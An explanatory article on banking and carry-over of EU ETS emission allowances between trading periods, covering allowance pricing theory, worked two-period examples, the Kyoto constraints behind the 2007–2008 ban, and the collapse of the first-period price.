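# Banking restrictions between EU ETS trading periods, and carry-over rules for AI compute entitlements

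## What an allowance is and what carrying it over does to its price

The European Union Emissions Trading System (EU ETS) opened in 2005 as the world's first cap-and-trade programme for carbon dioxide. In such a programme, a government limits total emissions, issues tradable rights that add up to the limit, and requires each polluter to hand in one right for every tonne it emits. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare rights to firms that cannot.

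The EU issues these rights for blocks of years, so it has had to decide what happens to unused rights when a block ends. Rights left over from 2005–2007 expired worthless, while those left over from 2008–2012 stayed valid and passed into later years in large numbers. Keeping an unused right for later is called banking, or carry-over, and economists had worked out much of its effect on prices before the EU market opened. Any government that rations something else with dated quotas, including computing power for artificial intelligence (AI), faces the same decision.

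### Cap, allowance and surrender

The cap is the limit on total emissions. Ellerman and Joskow (2008), in *The European Union's Emissions Trading System in perspective*, describe a cap covering about 12,000 installations: power stations, listed industrial sectors and any combustion plant above 20 megawatts of thermal input. These produced about half of the EU's carbon dioxide. At first, each member state proposed a quantity for the installations on its own territory, the European Commission (the EU's executive) reviewed the proposal, and the cap was the sum of 25, later 27, national decisions.

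An allowance is a tradable right. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2003/87/EC* (2003), the law that created the system, defines it as a right "to emit one tonne of carbon dioxide equivalent during a specified period". The phrase "during a specified period" is the legal source of the banking problem. Governments had to give away at least 95% of allowances in the first period and at least 90% in the second. Using a free allowance still has a cost, because the firm gives up the chance to sell it.

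By 30 April each year, each operator must hand over, or surrender, allowances equal to its verified emissions in the previous calendar year, and the authorities cancel them. An operator that hands over too few pays a penalty of €100 for each missing tonne (€40 in 2005–2007). It must still surrender the missing allowances the following year, and its government publishes its name.

A trading period, or phase, is a block of years with its own cap and its own allowances. Phase I ran from 2005 to 2007, Phase II from 2008 to 2012, and Phase III from 2013 to 2020. Phase IV runs from 2021 to 2030. Phase I was a trial meant to get registries, monitoring and a market working before 2008, when the EU's emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, took effect.

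### Carry-over from year to year and from period to period

Within a trading period, an allowance's year of issue hardly mattered. A firm with allowances to spare in 2005 could keep them for 2006 or 2007. It could also borrow, using an allowance issued for a later year to cover this year's emissions. Borrowing was possible because governments issued each year's allowances by 28 February, two months before firms had to account for the year just ended, although no article of the directive set up a borrowing scheme. A firm that had emitted too much in 2005 could therefore meet its April 2006 deadline with allowances for 2006. Ellerman and Trotignon (2009), in *Cross Border Trading and Borrowing in the EU ETS*, examined the central registry's surrender records and found that firms did borrow.

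Some borrowing of this kind happens even in schemes that forbid it. Hasegawa and Salant (2015) point out in *The Dynamics of Pollution Permits* that no programme checks compliance continuously. A firm that settles once a year can therefore emit in March and buy the allowances to cover those emissions in December.

Firms could not, however, carry allowances between 2007 and 2008 in either direction. First-period allowances were valid only for first-period emissions, and four months into the new period the authorities had to cancel whatever remained. A firm could therefore use its allowances across 2005, 2006 and 2007, but could not use any left over after April 2008. Ellerman and Joskow count this among the major design flaws of the trial period, although they find the reason for it understandable. From Phase II onward, the EU allowed unlimited banking between periods but still no borrowing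 between them. The European Parliament and Council later amended the article on validity so that allowances issued from 2013 onward are valid indefinitely.

### What a bankable allowance is worth

Suppose an allowance costs €20 today, traders expect it to cost €22 in a year, and safe savings earn 5%. Buying now and selling in a year would return an expected 10%. The directive lets any person hold allowances, so traders as well as polluters can do this. Their purchases raise today's price, and the allowances they save for next year lower the price expected then, until the expected gain is no more than 5%.

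Now suppose traders expect a price of only €20.50 next year. Holding an allowance would then return 2.5%, so nobody would want to hold one as an investment. Firms would rather use next year's allowances now. If the rules forbid this borrowing, no trade can close the gap between that return and the interest rate, and the price may rise more slowly than interest or even fall.

Rubin (1996), in *A Model of Intertemporal Emission Trading, Banking, and Borrowing*, put this reasoning into a continuous-time model in which firms foresee the future perfectly. As Hasegawa and Salant summarise his result, the price rises at the rate of interest when firms may both bank and borrow, and more slowly when they would like to borrow but may not. The first case is Hotelling's rule, which Harold Hotelling derived in 1931 for exhaustible resources such as oil. A fixed stock of allowances resembles an oil field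 because a tonne used today can't be used later, though an allowance costs nothing to extract or store.

Real firms do not foresee the future. Schennach (1998), in *The Economics of Pollution Permit Banking in the Context of Title IV*, extended the analysis to uncertainty, and Alberola and Chevallier (2007), in *European Carbon Prices and Banking Restrictions*, applied it to the EU market. Rearranged to give today's price, their equation is:

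Pₜ = (E[Pₜ₊₁] + ψ) / (1 + r + ρ)

Pₜ is today's price, E[Pₜ₊₁] is the price the market expects a year from now, and r is the riskless interest rate. The risk premium, ρ, is the extra return investors demand because the allowance price may move against them. The last term, ψ, is the convenience yield, which is the benefit of already holding allowances, so that a power company doesn't have to buy them in a hurry during an unexpectedly cold winter. A larger risk premium lowers today's price relative to the expected one, and a larger convenience yield raises it. With an expected price of €20, interest of 5%, a risk premium of 3% and a convenience yield of 40 cents, today's price is €18.89. With interest alone, it would be €19.05.

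Earlier work on the American sulphur market attributed the convenience yield mainly to transaction costs. Schennach shows that a very similar yield arises without them, because a bank of allowances cannot fall below zero. The bank can absorb an unexpected drop in demand by growing, but it can offset an unexpected jump only until it is empty. A surprise shortage can therefore raise the price by more than an equal surprise surplus lowers it, and firms keep some allowances as insurance even when they expect a poor return on them.

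Schennach's model describes the Acid Rain Program, the United States market for sulphur dioxide from power plants. The program had a lenient phase from 1995 to 1999 and a stricter one from 2000, with unlimited banking and no borrowing. Without banking, the price would have jumped in 2000. With banking, firms cut emissions more than they must in the lenient phase and save the unused allowances. The price then rises smoothly at the rate of interest, and emissions decline gradually until, well into the strict phase, they equal the yearly issue of allowances and the saved allowances run out. After that, the price stays flat if demand for electricity is constant, and rises more slowly than the rate of interest if demand grows.

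Only the total number of extra allowances therefore matters, not the year in which the government hands them out, as long as the bank never runs out during the lenient phase. News about the distant future also moves the price at once. Schennach gives the example of cheaper low-sulphur coal, which reached power plants after the government deregulated the railways. The whole price path drops immediately. Emissions fall at first but later rise above what they would otherwise have been, because the total number of allowances has not changed and firms eventually use them all.

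The Acid Rain Program came reasonably close to following Hotelling's rule. *The European carbon market (2005-2007)* (Chevallier, 2008) reports that power plants in the program used only 26.4 million of the 38.1 million allowances they received for 1995–1999 and banked the rest. It also cites work by Ellerman and Montero, who compared this banking with the least-cost pattern and judged it reasonably efficient. But the paper adds that Hotelling's rule usually lacks empirical support, so it is safer to read the rule as a benchmark than as a forecast.

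### What an expiring allowance is worth

The pricing equation links each year's price to the next year's. If allowances expire, these links end in the last year the allowances are valid, and the price in that year depends on a simple count.

A Phase I allowance covered emissions up to 31 December 2007, and firms had to surrender it by 30 April 2008. From January 2008, firms could no longer reduce those emissions, and the number of allowances was fixed too. If there were even slightly more allowances than tonnes emitted, holders of the spare ones would compete to sell something with no further use, and the price would fall to zero. If there were too few, some firms would have to go without, and buyers would pay anything up to the cost of non-compliance. That cost was the €40 penalty plus the price of a 2008 allowance, because the firm still had to cover the missing tonne from the next period's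 supply.

Before the count is known, the price is an average of these two outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To estimate the probability that traders assign to a shortage, Alberola and Chevallier use a ratio devised by Ellerman and Parsons. It divides the price of a first-period allowance by the sum of the second-period price and €40. Both are futures prices, agreed now for delivery on a later date. If a second-period allowance costs €20, a first-period allowance will end at either €0 or €60, so a price of €15 implies a 25% chance of a shortage, leaving interest and risk aside. Near the end of the period, a small revision to the emissions figures can change that probability, and therefore the price, by a large amount. Phase I ended in surplus, with a price close to zero.

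Since Phase II, the EU has let firms bank allowances for the next period but not borrow from it. A surplus allowance therefore keeps some value at the end of a period, because a firm can use it later. A shortage at that point could still drive the price up towards the penalty, though firms with banked allowances are much less likely to run short.

### A two-period example

A small example shows how a ban on banking affects prices, costs and emissions. Firms would emit 100 tonnes in each of two periods if emitting were free. The government issues 105 allowances for the first period and 85 for the second. The marginal cost of abatement, meaning the cost of the last tonne cut, is €2 times the number of tonnes cut, so cutting 5 tonnes costs €25 in total and cutting 10 costs €100. *The Reformed EU ETS* (Bocklet, Hintermayer and colleagues, 2019) models the EU market with a cost function of the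 same shape. In each period firms cut until the last tonne costs as much as an allowance. The interest rate is zero at first, and everyone knows both caps in advance.

Suppose first that banking is forbidden. In period one, firms need 100 allowances and have 105, so they cut no emissions, the price is €0 and 5 allowances expire. In period two, they need 100 and have 85, so they must cut emissions by 15 tonnes. The price rises to €30, and the cuts cost €225 in total.

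If firms can bank allowances, they save them, because without banking an allowance is worth nothing in period one and €30 in period two. They keep the 5 spare allowances and cut emissions in period one to save more, until the prices in the two periods are equal. Across both periods they have 190 allowances against 200 tonnes of uncontrolled emissions, so they must cut 10 tonnes, and the cheapest way is to cut 5 in each period. They then emit 95 tonnes in each period and carry 10 allowances forward. The price is €10 in both periods, and the total cost is €50.

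| Case | Emissions in periods 1 and 2 (tonnes) | Total (tonnes) | Allowance prices | Abatement cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking forbidden | 100 and 85 | 185 | €0 and €30 | €225 |
| Banking allowed, no interest | 95 and 95 | 190 | €10 and €10 | €50 |
| Same total as under the ban, cuts spread evenly | 92.5 and 92.5 | 185 | €15 and €15 | €112.50 |
| Banking allowed, 10% interest | 95.24 and 94.76 | 190 | €9.52 and €10.48 | €50.11 before discounting |

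Flexibility explains only part of the difference between €225 and €50, because firms also emit less under the ban, 185 tonnes compared with 190 with banking. The third row of the table separates the two effects. Had firms spread the ban's 15 tonnes of abatement evenly, they would have paid €112.50 instead of €225. The extra €112.50 they pay under the ban comes from bad timing and brings no environmental benefit. The remaining €62.50 of the difference is the cost of emitting 5 tonnes less.

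A ban therefore both cancels the surplus and stops firms from smoothing their effort over time. A government can cancel the surplus and still let firms smooth their effort if it allows banking and issues 80 allowances in period two instead of 85. Firms will then choose to cut 7.5 tonnes in each period, and total emissions will be 185 at a cost of €112.50. However, the government has to predict the surplus or correct the cap once it sees how large the surplus is, whereas a ban cancels any surplus without a forecast.

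With interest at 10%, firms prefer to delay some of the cost of cutting emissions. The second price must now be 1.1 times the first, and the cuts must still add up to 10 tonnes. Firms therefore cut 4.76 tonnes in the first period at a price of about €9.52, and 5.24 tonnes in the second at about €10.48. This price gap is much smaller than the one the ban caused.

Banking does not help if the caps are reversed. If the government issues 85 allowances in period one and 105 in period two, firms have none to spare in period one, so the prices are €30 and then €0 whether or not banking is allowed. Only borrowing allowances from period two would bring both prices to €10.

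The example also assumes that firms know what is coming and respond sensibly. Schleich, Ehrhart and colleagues tested such a ban, with lenient early targets, in a simulation with German companies and a control group of students. Their findings suggest that an EU-wide ban would cause efficiency losses beyond those from the missing flexibility. Alberola and Chevallier report that the same line of research found too little investment in abatement while the early price was low, then a price peak and too much investment once the cap tightened. This evidence suggests that the €225 in the example is, if anything, a low estimate of what a ban would cost.

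### What banking does to emissions

Banking changes when firms emit and, in cases like the example, how much. Compared with a strict cap in each period, it moves emissions from early years to late ones. Chevallier explains that for this to be good for the environment, caps must be tightening and damage must be convex, meaning each extra tonne in a given year does more harm than the one before. Two years of moderate emissions then do less harm than one year of high emissions and one of low emissions.

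This argument assumes that total emissions stay the same, but in the example above banking raises them. Suppose damage grows with the square of each period's emissions. With caps of 100 and 90, where nothing would expire, banking lowers the damage index slightly, from 18,100 to 18,050. With the original caps of 105 and 85, the index is 17,225 under the ban and 18,050 with banking, because the 5 allowances that would have expired add more damage than smoothing removes. Banking such a surplus helps the environment only if damage rises very steeply in the worst year. Chevallier also cites laboratory experiments by Cason and Gangadharan in which banking increased both non-compliance and total emissions when enforcement was weak.

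Banking lowers emissions in early years but raises them in later ones. In the example, firms emit 95 tonnes in a period that the government had capped at 85. The same happens on a larger scale in Schennach's model, where emissions exceed the yearly issue of allowances until the bank is gone. This shift matters if a tonne does more harm later, or if the government tightened the later cap because it needed lower emissions in those particular years. A large bank can delay the effect of a stricter cap for a long time, which became a real possibility in the EU once firms had carried a large surplus out of 2012.

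Kling and Rubin (1997) found in *Bankable permits for the control of environmental pollution* that firms with complete freedom to move emissions through time will in many cases pollute too much in early periods and too little in later ones. This looks like the opposite of Chevallier's conclusion, but their firms can borrow as well as bank, and they compare the result with the best possible path for society, while Chevallier compares it with a fixed cap in each period. If neither the cost of abatement nor the harm from a tonne changes over the years, the best policy is the same amount of abatement every year. But firms discount future costs, so they put abatement off. Under Hotelling's rule with 5% interest, the allowance price after 30 years is more than four times the starting price. If marginal cost is proportional to abatement, as in the example, firms cut more than four times as much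 at the end as at the beginning. So banking can lead to too many emissions in later years if firms use a large stock of saved allowances under a tighter cap, while free borrowing mainly risks too many emissions in the early years.

Kling and Rubin's remedy is to pay interest in allowances. At 5%, a firm that banks one allowance gets back 1.05 a year later, and a firm that borrows one owes 1.05. This cancels the incentive to delay and gives a constant price. In the example with 10% interest, a 10% return on banked allowances would bring both prices to about €9.05 and emissions to 95.48 tonnes in each period. Because the interest consists of new allowances, total emissions would also rise to almost 191 tonnes unless the government issued fewer at the start. Kling and Rubin warn that the scheme works only if each tonne does the same harm regardless of how much is emitted and when. Later work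 by Leiby and Rubin, which Hasegawa and Salant review, covers more general kinds of damage, but the regulator then has to know so much about costs and harm that it might do as well to set the right cap for each year and forbid banking and borrowing.

Uncertainty about abatement costs also affects whether a regulator should allow banking and borrowing. Yates and Cronshaw, whose work Hasegawa and Salant review, studied a regulator that does not know firms' abatement costs. Banking and borrowing save firms money but leave the regulator unsure when the pollution will occur. Under Yates and Cronshaw's assumptions, they are worth allowing only if the marginal damage curve is flatter than the marginal cost curve, meaning that an extra tonne of pollution in one year raises the harm of the next tonne by less than an extra tonne of abatement raises the cost of abating the next.

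Carbon dioxide probably meets this condition over the few years of a trading period. Its harm depends on the stock that has built up in the atmosphere, so moving a tonne from 2007 to 2008 makes very little difference to the climate, and total emissions matter much more. The environmental benefit of banning banking for carbon dioxide therefore comes almost entirely from cancelling allowances, and preventing smoothing is close to a pure loss.

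## Why governments barred 2007 allowances from use in 2008

National emission limits under the Kyoto Protocol took effect on 1 January 2008, so it mattered a great deal to governments whether a firm emitted a tonne of carbon dioxide in 2007 or in 2008, even though the timing made little difference to the climate. EU law let each government decide whether firms could exchange leftover first-period allowances for new ones. Nearly all refused from the start, and the last two, France and Poland, had refused by March 2007.

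### Article 13 as first adopted

Article 13(1) of the European Union's *Directive 2003/87/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2003) makes each allowance valid only for the period for which a government issued it.

The second paragraph governs the change from 2007 to 2008. Four months into the new period, the authorities cancel leftover allowances, and governments "may" then issue new ones, valid for 2008–2012, to replace them. The third paragraph governs every later change of period. The authorities again cancel leftover allowances after four months, but governments "shall" issue replacements.

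The directive let each government decide whether to allow carry-over from 2007 to 2008, and a government that did nothing had in effect refused. For later periods, the directive required governments to allow it.

In both cases the old allowance ceased to exist. Banking between periods was legally an exchange, in which the authority cancelled an old allowance and issued a new one. This was difficult for governments because the new allowance came from the new period's supply.

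Governments could also take a middle course. Recital 9, part of the directive's explanatory preamble, allowed them to limit the exchange to allowances matching emission reductions that the holder had made on their territory between 2005 and 2007. Traders who had only bought cheap surplus allowances would not qualify.

### The Kyoto budget

The 15 countries that made up the EU before 2004 had promised under the Kyoto Protocol to cut their joint emissions to 8% below the 1990 level in 2008–2012. They divided this target among themselves in a Burden-Sharing Agreement. Most of the countries that joined in 2004 had their own Kyoto targets. Each country with a target received a fixed number of assigned amount units (AAUs), each of which covered one tonne of emissions at any time in the five years. The country needed enough units to cover all its emissions, including those from cars, homes and farms,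 and could buy more abroad if it ran short.

Suppose a country has 1,000 million AAUs. It issues 450 million allowances to power stations and factories, which leaves 550 million AAUs to cover everyone else's emissions. The country needs an AAU for each allowance because the tonne it permits will count towards the national total. If a firm sells an allowance abroad, an AAU moves to the buyer's country with it.

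Firms now present 20 million leftover allowances from 2007 for replacement. No AAUs back these allowances, because Kyoto set no limits for 2005–2007. If the government replaces them on top of the 450 million, only 530 million tonnes remain for cars, homes and farms. If it takes the replacements out of the 450 million, firms without leftovers receive fewer allowances. It could also buy 20 million units abroad, which would cost taxpayers €200 million at €10 each.

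Schleich and Betz (2005) warn in *Incentives for energy efficiency and innovation in the European Emission Trading System* that a government that chose the first course might miss its national target unless sectors outside the trading system made up the difference. *Efficiency Aspects of National Allocation Plans*, from the Mannheim economic research institute ZEW, makes the same point about generous allocation in general. Extra allowances for energy and industry force large cuts on households and transport, while firms with too many allowances are likely to forgo cheap emission reductions.

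Alberola and Chevallier mention another Kyoto rule, the commitment period reserve. It required each country to keep about 90% of its AAUs, or enough for five times its latest yearly emissions if that was less, so that countries would not sell units they would later need. Under the 90% limit, a net 100 million AAUs could leave the country in the example. If its firms exchanged 20 million leftover allowances and sold the new ones to foreign buyers, they would use up a fifth of that margin. Once the margin was gone, no firm in the country could sell allowances abroad until some AAUs came back.

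A government could have prepared for the exchange by holding back part of its second-period total, but it would have had to guess how much. The European Union required governments to submit their plans for 2008–2012 by the end of June 2006 and fix their totals by the end of that year. They would learn the number of leftover allowances only after firms had surrendered allowances for their 2007 emissions in April 2008. Schleich and Betz considered that number very difficult to forecast.

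Cross-border trading made the forecast even harder. Each country had its own Kyoto budget, but firms could sell allowances anywhere in the EU, and Article 13 let a government replace any allowances a person held, regardless of which country had issued them. If one country had offered an unrestricted exchange while the others refused, holders across Europe would have sold their leftover allowances to buyers there, and that country would have had to cover the whole EU's surplus from its own Kyoto budget.

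### France and Poland

In spring 2005, only France and Poland planned to allow carry-over, though Malta had yet to decide. Both limited it along the lines of recital 9. According to Schleich and Betz, the two countries tied the amount a firm could carry over to emission reductions from actual investments. France restricted it to the difference between a firm's original allocation and its actual emissions, so nobody could buy allowances just to carry them over.

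A French plant with 100 allowances and 90 tonnes of emissions could therefore carry over at most 10. This ceiling kept out foreign surpluses but by itself did little to keep out French ones. A plant could have 10 allowances to spare because it had bought a better boiler, lost customers or received too many allowances from the government.

Both governments gave up the idea while negotiating their plans for 2008–2012 with the European Commission. Alberola and Chevallier list the correspondence:

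| Date | France | Poland |
|---|---|---|
| 30 June 2006 | | Sends its plan, which the Commission registers on 6 July |
| 28 September 2006 | Sends its plan | |
| 27 October 2006 | Sends more information | |
| 28 November 2006 | Withdraws its submission | |
| 29 December 2006 | Writes again | Sends more information |
| 9 January 2007 | | Writes again |
| 26 March 2007 | Commission decision | Commission decision |

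More letters followed in January and March 2007, the last on 15 March, and the decisions of 26 March confirmed the ban. Because the letters covered each plan as a whole, it is unclear from the dates exactly when either government changed its mind about carry-over. But firms in the two countries got a final answer only nine months before the first period ended. Alberola and Chevallier also find a link between the French announcements and first-period prices, but none for the Polish announcements.

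### A dilemma between governments

Kyoto explains why a single government would refuse carry-over. In *Banning Banking in EU Emissions Trading?*, Schleich, Ehrhart and colleagues (2006) argue that under reasonable assumptions an EU-wide ban is the equilibrium, meaning that no government can gain by changing its decision while the others keep theirs. The result may be a prisoners' dilemma, in which every state had a reason to ban carry-over even though each would have been better off if all had allowed it.

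Some invented figures show how this can happen. Two countries, A and B, share one allowance market, and firms in each hold 10 million unused 2007 allowances. Each one that either government exchanges for a new allowance is worth €6 to each country, because firms in both get a steadier price and time their investments better. The AAU behind the new allowance costs €10, and only the issuing country pays for it.

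If both countries allow the exchange, each gains €120 million from the 20 million leftover allowances exchanged and pays €100 million for its own 10 million. If only A allows it, without restrictions, all 20 million end up in A. Each country still gains €120 million, but A pays €200 million and B pays nothing.

| Net gain in € million | B allows carry-over | B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| A allows carry-over | A 20, B 20 | A −80, B 120 |
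| A refuses | A 120, B −80 | A 0, B 0 |

A does better by refusing, whatever B does. The same is true of B, so both refuse and gain nothing, although each could have gained €20 million. A restriction like the French one reduces the possible loss but doesn't change the outcome. If A exchanges only its own firms' 10 million leftover allowances while B refuses, A loses €40 million instead of €80 million, which is still worse than refusing.

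The cost of an AAU was not the same for every country, however. Poland had units to spare because its emissions had fallen far below its Kyoto limit after its heavy industry shrank in the 1990s. If a country can sell a spare unit for only €3, every exchange brings it a net gain of €3 even when the other country refuses, so it faces no dilemma. This may be why Poland was willing to allow carry-over at first, but it does not explain why France was, since France had much less room under its limit.

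It is also uncertain whether general carry-over would have made every country better off. In the earlier two-period example, banking saves money because cutting a tonne in the first period allows firms to emit one more in the second. But under Kyoto, if a French cement works had cut a tonne in 2006, France would have received no extra AAU for it. If the works had then used the leftover allowance to emit an extra tonne in 2009, someone else in France would have had to emit a tonne less, or the government would have had to buy a unit abroad or use a spare one.

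Much of the saving from flexibility therefore disappears at the national level. The remaining benefit comes mainly from earlier investment and steadier prices. A kiln rebuilt in 2006 still emits less in 2009, and firms that start early avoid a rush. If that benefit is €4 per exchanged allowance instead of €6, each country in the example loses €20 million when both allow carry-over. A general ban is then the best outcome for both, so coordination would not improve on it.

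Schleich, Ehrhart and colleagues made this argument in a December 2004 working paper, well before France and Poland changed their plans. The two reversals are consistent with the argument but are weak evidence for it, because both governments were negotiating with the Commission and the first emissions figures had by then shown a surplus that would have made the exchange more expensive.

Schleich and colleagues say member states should have coordinated their decisions to avoid the dilemma. The directive already coordinated decisions for later periods by using the word "shall", which bound every government.

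### The German trading game

The value of carry-over depends partly on how badly firms plan without it. The same researchers had evidence on this from the simulation mentioned earlier, a trading game that began in southwest Germany in early 2002, three years before the real market opened. Baden-Württemberg's state environment ministry commissioned it. *Simulating Emissions Trading in Southwest Germany* (Schleich, Betz and colleagues, 2003) describes 15 companies, including producers of electricity, cement, glass, steel and paper. *Know-how deficiencies in emissions trading*, an article on the EU's research news site CORDIS, puts the number of players at 12 and reports that they played nine years of trading in three afternoons.

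Each company used its own data to calculate its emissions and identify measures that could reduce them between 2005 and 2013. The companies then traded allowances on an internet platform, where their trades determined the price. The researchers ran two versions of the game, one in which companies received free allowances based on past emissions (grandfathering) and one with a hybrid system that included an auction. A control group of students played both versions with the companies' data. In *Strategic Aspects of Co2-Emissions Trading*, Ehrhart, Hoppe and colleagues (2003) describe the design as a combination of a field experiment and a controlled laboratory experiment.

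When early targets were generous and banking was banned, the players made the errors described earlier. They invested too little in abatement in 2005–2007 and too much in 2008–2009.

Ehrhart, Hoppe and colleagues (2005), in *The role of auctions and forward markets in the EU ETS*, report that players also chose the wrong measures within each period, so the same cuts in the same years cost more than necessary. Suppose one firm can cut a tonne for €5 and another for €20. At a reliable price of €10, the first firm makes the cut and the second buys an allowance. But if the first expects the price to collapse and the second fears a shortage, only the second makes the cut, and the tonne costs €15 more than it needed to. A ban on banking makes such disagreements more likely, because the price at the end of the period may be very high or zero.

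Applying the size of these losses to the real market would be risky. According to CORDIS, the students did better than the companies under the same conditions, so inexperience must account for some of the waste. Project leader Joachim Schleich noticed that companies were reluctant to use trading to save money, although they traded more often and took more risks as the game went on. With so few players, each had far more influence on the price than one firm would in a market of about 12,000 installations. The two versions differed mainly in how companies obtained their allowances, so comparing them is more informative about auctions than about the ban.

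### Auctions, futures and other partial remedies

Ehrhart and colleagues' simulations were consistent with their idea that auctions and forward markets lead to more reliable prices and lower costs. If a government holds an auction before a trading period, firms base their bids on what it would cost them to cut emissions, so the result gives everyone an early indication of how scarce allowances are. On a forward (or futures) market, a company choosing a boiler in 2006 can see the price of a 2008 allowance. It can also sell in advance the allowances that the boiler will save from 2008 onward.

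But these remedies don't stop allowances saved before 2008 from expiring. If there is a surplus, an auction will only reveal sooner that allowances are worth little.

Governments auctioned hardly any first-period allowances. Schleich and Betz found that only Denmark, Hungary, Ireland and Lithuania had decided to auction any. Together these auctions covered 4.5 million tonnes a year, or 0.2% of the EU total.

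A forward market developed, but the ban made its prices harder to interpret. When banking is possible, traders can buy allowances now and hold them for delivery, which keeps the futures price from rising much above the current price plus interest. During Phase I, nobody could do this for a Phase II contract, because Phase I allowances would expire before delivery. Daskalakis, in *Temporal Restrictions on Emissions Trading*, estimates that these contracts included a risk premium averaging about 28% of the futures price. At that average, a €20 contract would include a €5.60 premium and imply an expected price of €14.40. A firm that took the €20 as a forecast would have overestimated the reward for cutting emissions after 2007.

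Ellerman (2005) expected firms to get around the ban through what he called surrogate banking. In a December 2005 presentation, he predicted that this would pull the 2007 price towards the expected 2008 price and that the all-or-nothing outcome was unlikely. Firms short of allowances could postpone some emissions from late 2007 to early 2008 and would then have five years to make up for them. They could also use certified emission reductions (CERs), which are credits from projects in developing countries. A firm with both allowances and CERs could surrender its expiring allowances first and save the CERs for 2008.

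The first-period price fell almost to zero while second-period allowances kept their value. Postponing emissions helps in a shortage, but the first period ended in surplus. To use it up, firms would have had to bring emissions forward from 2008, and a power station cannot generate January's electricity in December. Credits could not help much either because, according to Alberola and Chevallier, the link between the European and international registries needed to deliver them was still not in place in October 2007.

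### The case for the ban

Governments had set their first-period totals with little reliable information about emissions. Schleich and Betz found that most countries planned to issue fewer allowances than their projected emissions, but that some projections, including those of Italy, Finland and the Netherlands, did not fit past trends. Few countries were issuing fewer allowances than their historic emissions. With unlimited carry-over, every allowance issued by mistake in 2005–2007 would have become a claim on a national emissions budget for 2008–2012. Companies would also have had more reason to lobby for a generous first-period allocation, since the extra allowances would have kept their value.

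The ban confined these mistakes to the trial period. Alberola and Chevallier suggest that governments may have given up flexibility in Phase I for a chance to correct the system's faults before Phase II. This is a good argument because the market was about to come under a binding limit. The surplus in 2007 weakened the incentive to cut emissions for a year or two, but if carried into 2008, it would have obliged governments to buy units, use up spare ones or find cuts elsewhere. The ban also made it easier for the Commission to set stricter totals for 2008–2012, because the Commission did not have to allow for an unknown number of old allowances.

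But the ban treated allowances that firms saved by cutting emissions the same as those they received because of bad forecasts. A firm that spent €15 to cut a tonne in 2006 and kept the allowance still lost it. Once firms expected a surplus, they had no reason to make further cuts for the rest of the period.

A limited exchange might have protected the Kyoto budget at a lower cost. The government in the earlier example could have announced that it would reserve 9 million of its 450 million second-period allowances for firms with leftover first-period allowances. If 20 million were left over, each would have been exchanged for 0.45 of a second-period allowance, and so would have kept almost half the value of one. The government would not have needed to forecast the surplus, although other firms would have received 9 million fewer allowances. But other governments would have needed to do the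 same. If the government had acted alone and attracted 200 million leftover allowances from across the EU, each would have been exchanged for only 0.045 of a second-period allowance, and its own firms would have had little reason to save any.

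## How the first-period allowance lost its value, 2005 to 2007

No government let firms exchange first-period allowances for second-period ones, so a first-period allowance was worth something only if firms turned out to need it by 30 April 2008. Traders still bid its price up from about €8 in January 2005 to about €30 in April 2006. Governments then published the first emissions figures, and by March 2007 the price was close to zero, while an allowance for 2008 still cost about €20.

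### The rise to €30

Before the market opened, analysts expected a price between €8 and €12. Alberola and Chevallier report a price of €8 on 1 January 2005. The price reached €20 within about five months and stayed near or above that level until April 2006.

Ellerman and Joskow list the reasons analysts gave at the time: a cold end to the winter, a dry summer in southern Europe, and expensive oil and gas. When gas is expensive, power companies burn more coal, which emits about twice as much carbon dioxide for the same electricity. Analysts therefore watched the switching price, the allowance price at which a typical company would save money by running a gas plant instead of a coal plant. The switching price stayed above the market price throughout, which persuaded many analysts that allowances were cheap. On 21 April 2006, the week before prices collapsed, the trade newsletter *Carbon Market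 Europe* ran a front-page guest editorial headlined "CO2 price still too low", which put the switching price at about €50.

Another cause, Ellerman and Joskow say with hindsight, was that many of the sellers had not joined the buyers in the market. Many western governments had given power companies fewer allowances than the companies expected to need, because they could switch fuels and faced no competition from outside Europe. The companies therefore had to buy allowances, and because they sold electricity in advance, they bought early to fix the cost of producing it.

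Most other industrial firms, and firms of all kinds in eastern Europe, had allowances to spare, but no deadline forced them to sell. Many were small and had little interest in trading. Some could not deliver allowances because their governments had not yet opened a registry. Poland, which became the largest net exporter, opened its registry only in July 2006. So the price reached €30 even though the market already had more allowances than it needed.

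### The fall of April 2006

France, Spain and the Walloon Region of Belgium were among the first to publish their verified emissions for 2005. When all the figures were in, installations had received 2,091 million allowances for the year and emitted 2,010 million tonnes, a surplus of about 4%. IEMA (2006), a British professional body for environmental managers, reported that the first-period price fell from €30 on 24 April to €11.50 on 2 May before recovering a little. In Ellerman and Joskow's weekly data, it fell by half, to about €15. The second-period price fell by only a third, to about €20.

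The 4% figure understated the surplus because it left out the allowances that governments were holding back for new plants and auctions. With those included, the three-year total averaged 2,183 million allowances a year, almost 9% more than firms had emitted in 2005.

The price fell more steeply because the first full set of emissions figures came out sixteen months into the thirty-six-month period, leaving little time for a cold winter or an economic boom to use up the surplus. Ellerman and Joskow think quarterly reports, which the American sulphur market already had, would have made the correction earlier and smaller.

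The first-period price was still above €15 in September 2006, then fell to almost nothing over six months. Companies that had kept spare allowances as a precaution now knew they would not need them, and sold them at low prices rather than get nothing. Power companies were by then selling electricity for 2008, and first-period allowances could not cover 2008 emissions. When governments published the 2006 emissions in April 2007, the price did not move.

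The fall in price benefited firms that had put off buying. British installations were short of allowances in every year, and Ellerman and Trotignon estimate that they covered about 70% of their 2005 deficit by borrowing from their 2006 allocation. They rolled the debt over and bought most of what they needed in the last year, when the average price was 14 cents. Their imports cost about €458 million over the three years, compared with at least €864 million if they had not borrowed. On the same estimates, German installations earned more from a net export of 2.55 million allowances in 2005 than they later paid for net imports of 32 million.

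### Ten cents for 2007, €20 for 2008

A futures contract for December 2008 had been trading since September 2005. In autumn 2007, with three months of the first period left, *Which Lessons Have We Learned from the 2005-2007 Trial Phase*, an editorial from the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), put the spot price at about 10 cents and the December 2008 price at €20. Both allowances covered one tonne of carbon dioxide, so covering a tonne emitted on 31 December 2007 cost about one two-hundredth as much as covering a tonne emitted the next day.

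The two prices stayed apart because firms could not keep their old allowances for use in 2008. If they could have, they would have bought old allowances at 10 cents and kept buying until the two prices met. The tighter cap from 2008 explains only why traders expected the later allowance to be expensive.

Daskalakis provides something close to a controlled comparison. During Phase I, futures for December 2006 and December 2007 moved almost exactly with the spot price, but futures for December 2008, 2009 and 2010 did not. From January 2008, those three contracts closely followed the new spot price. Their delivery dates were the same, but a trader could now buy an allowance on the spot market and hold it until delivery. *Why is Spot Carbon so Cheap and Future* (2021) calls the boundary between the periods a "seam" and therefore compares spot and futures prices only within each period.

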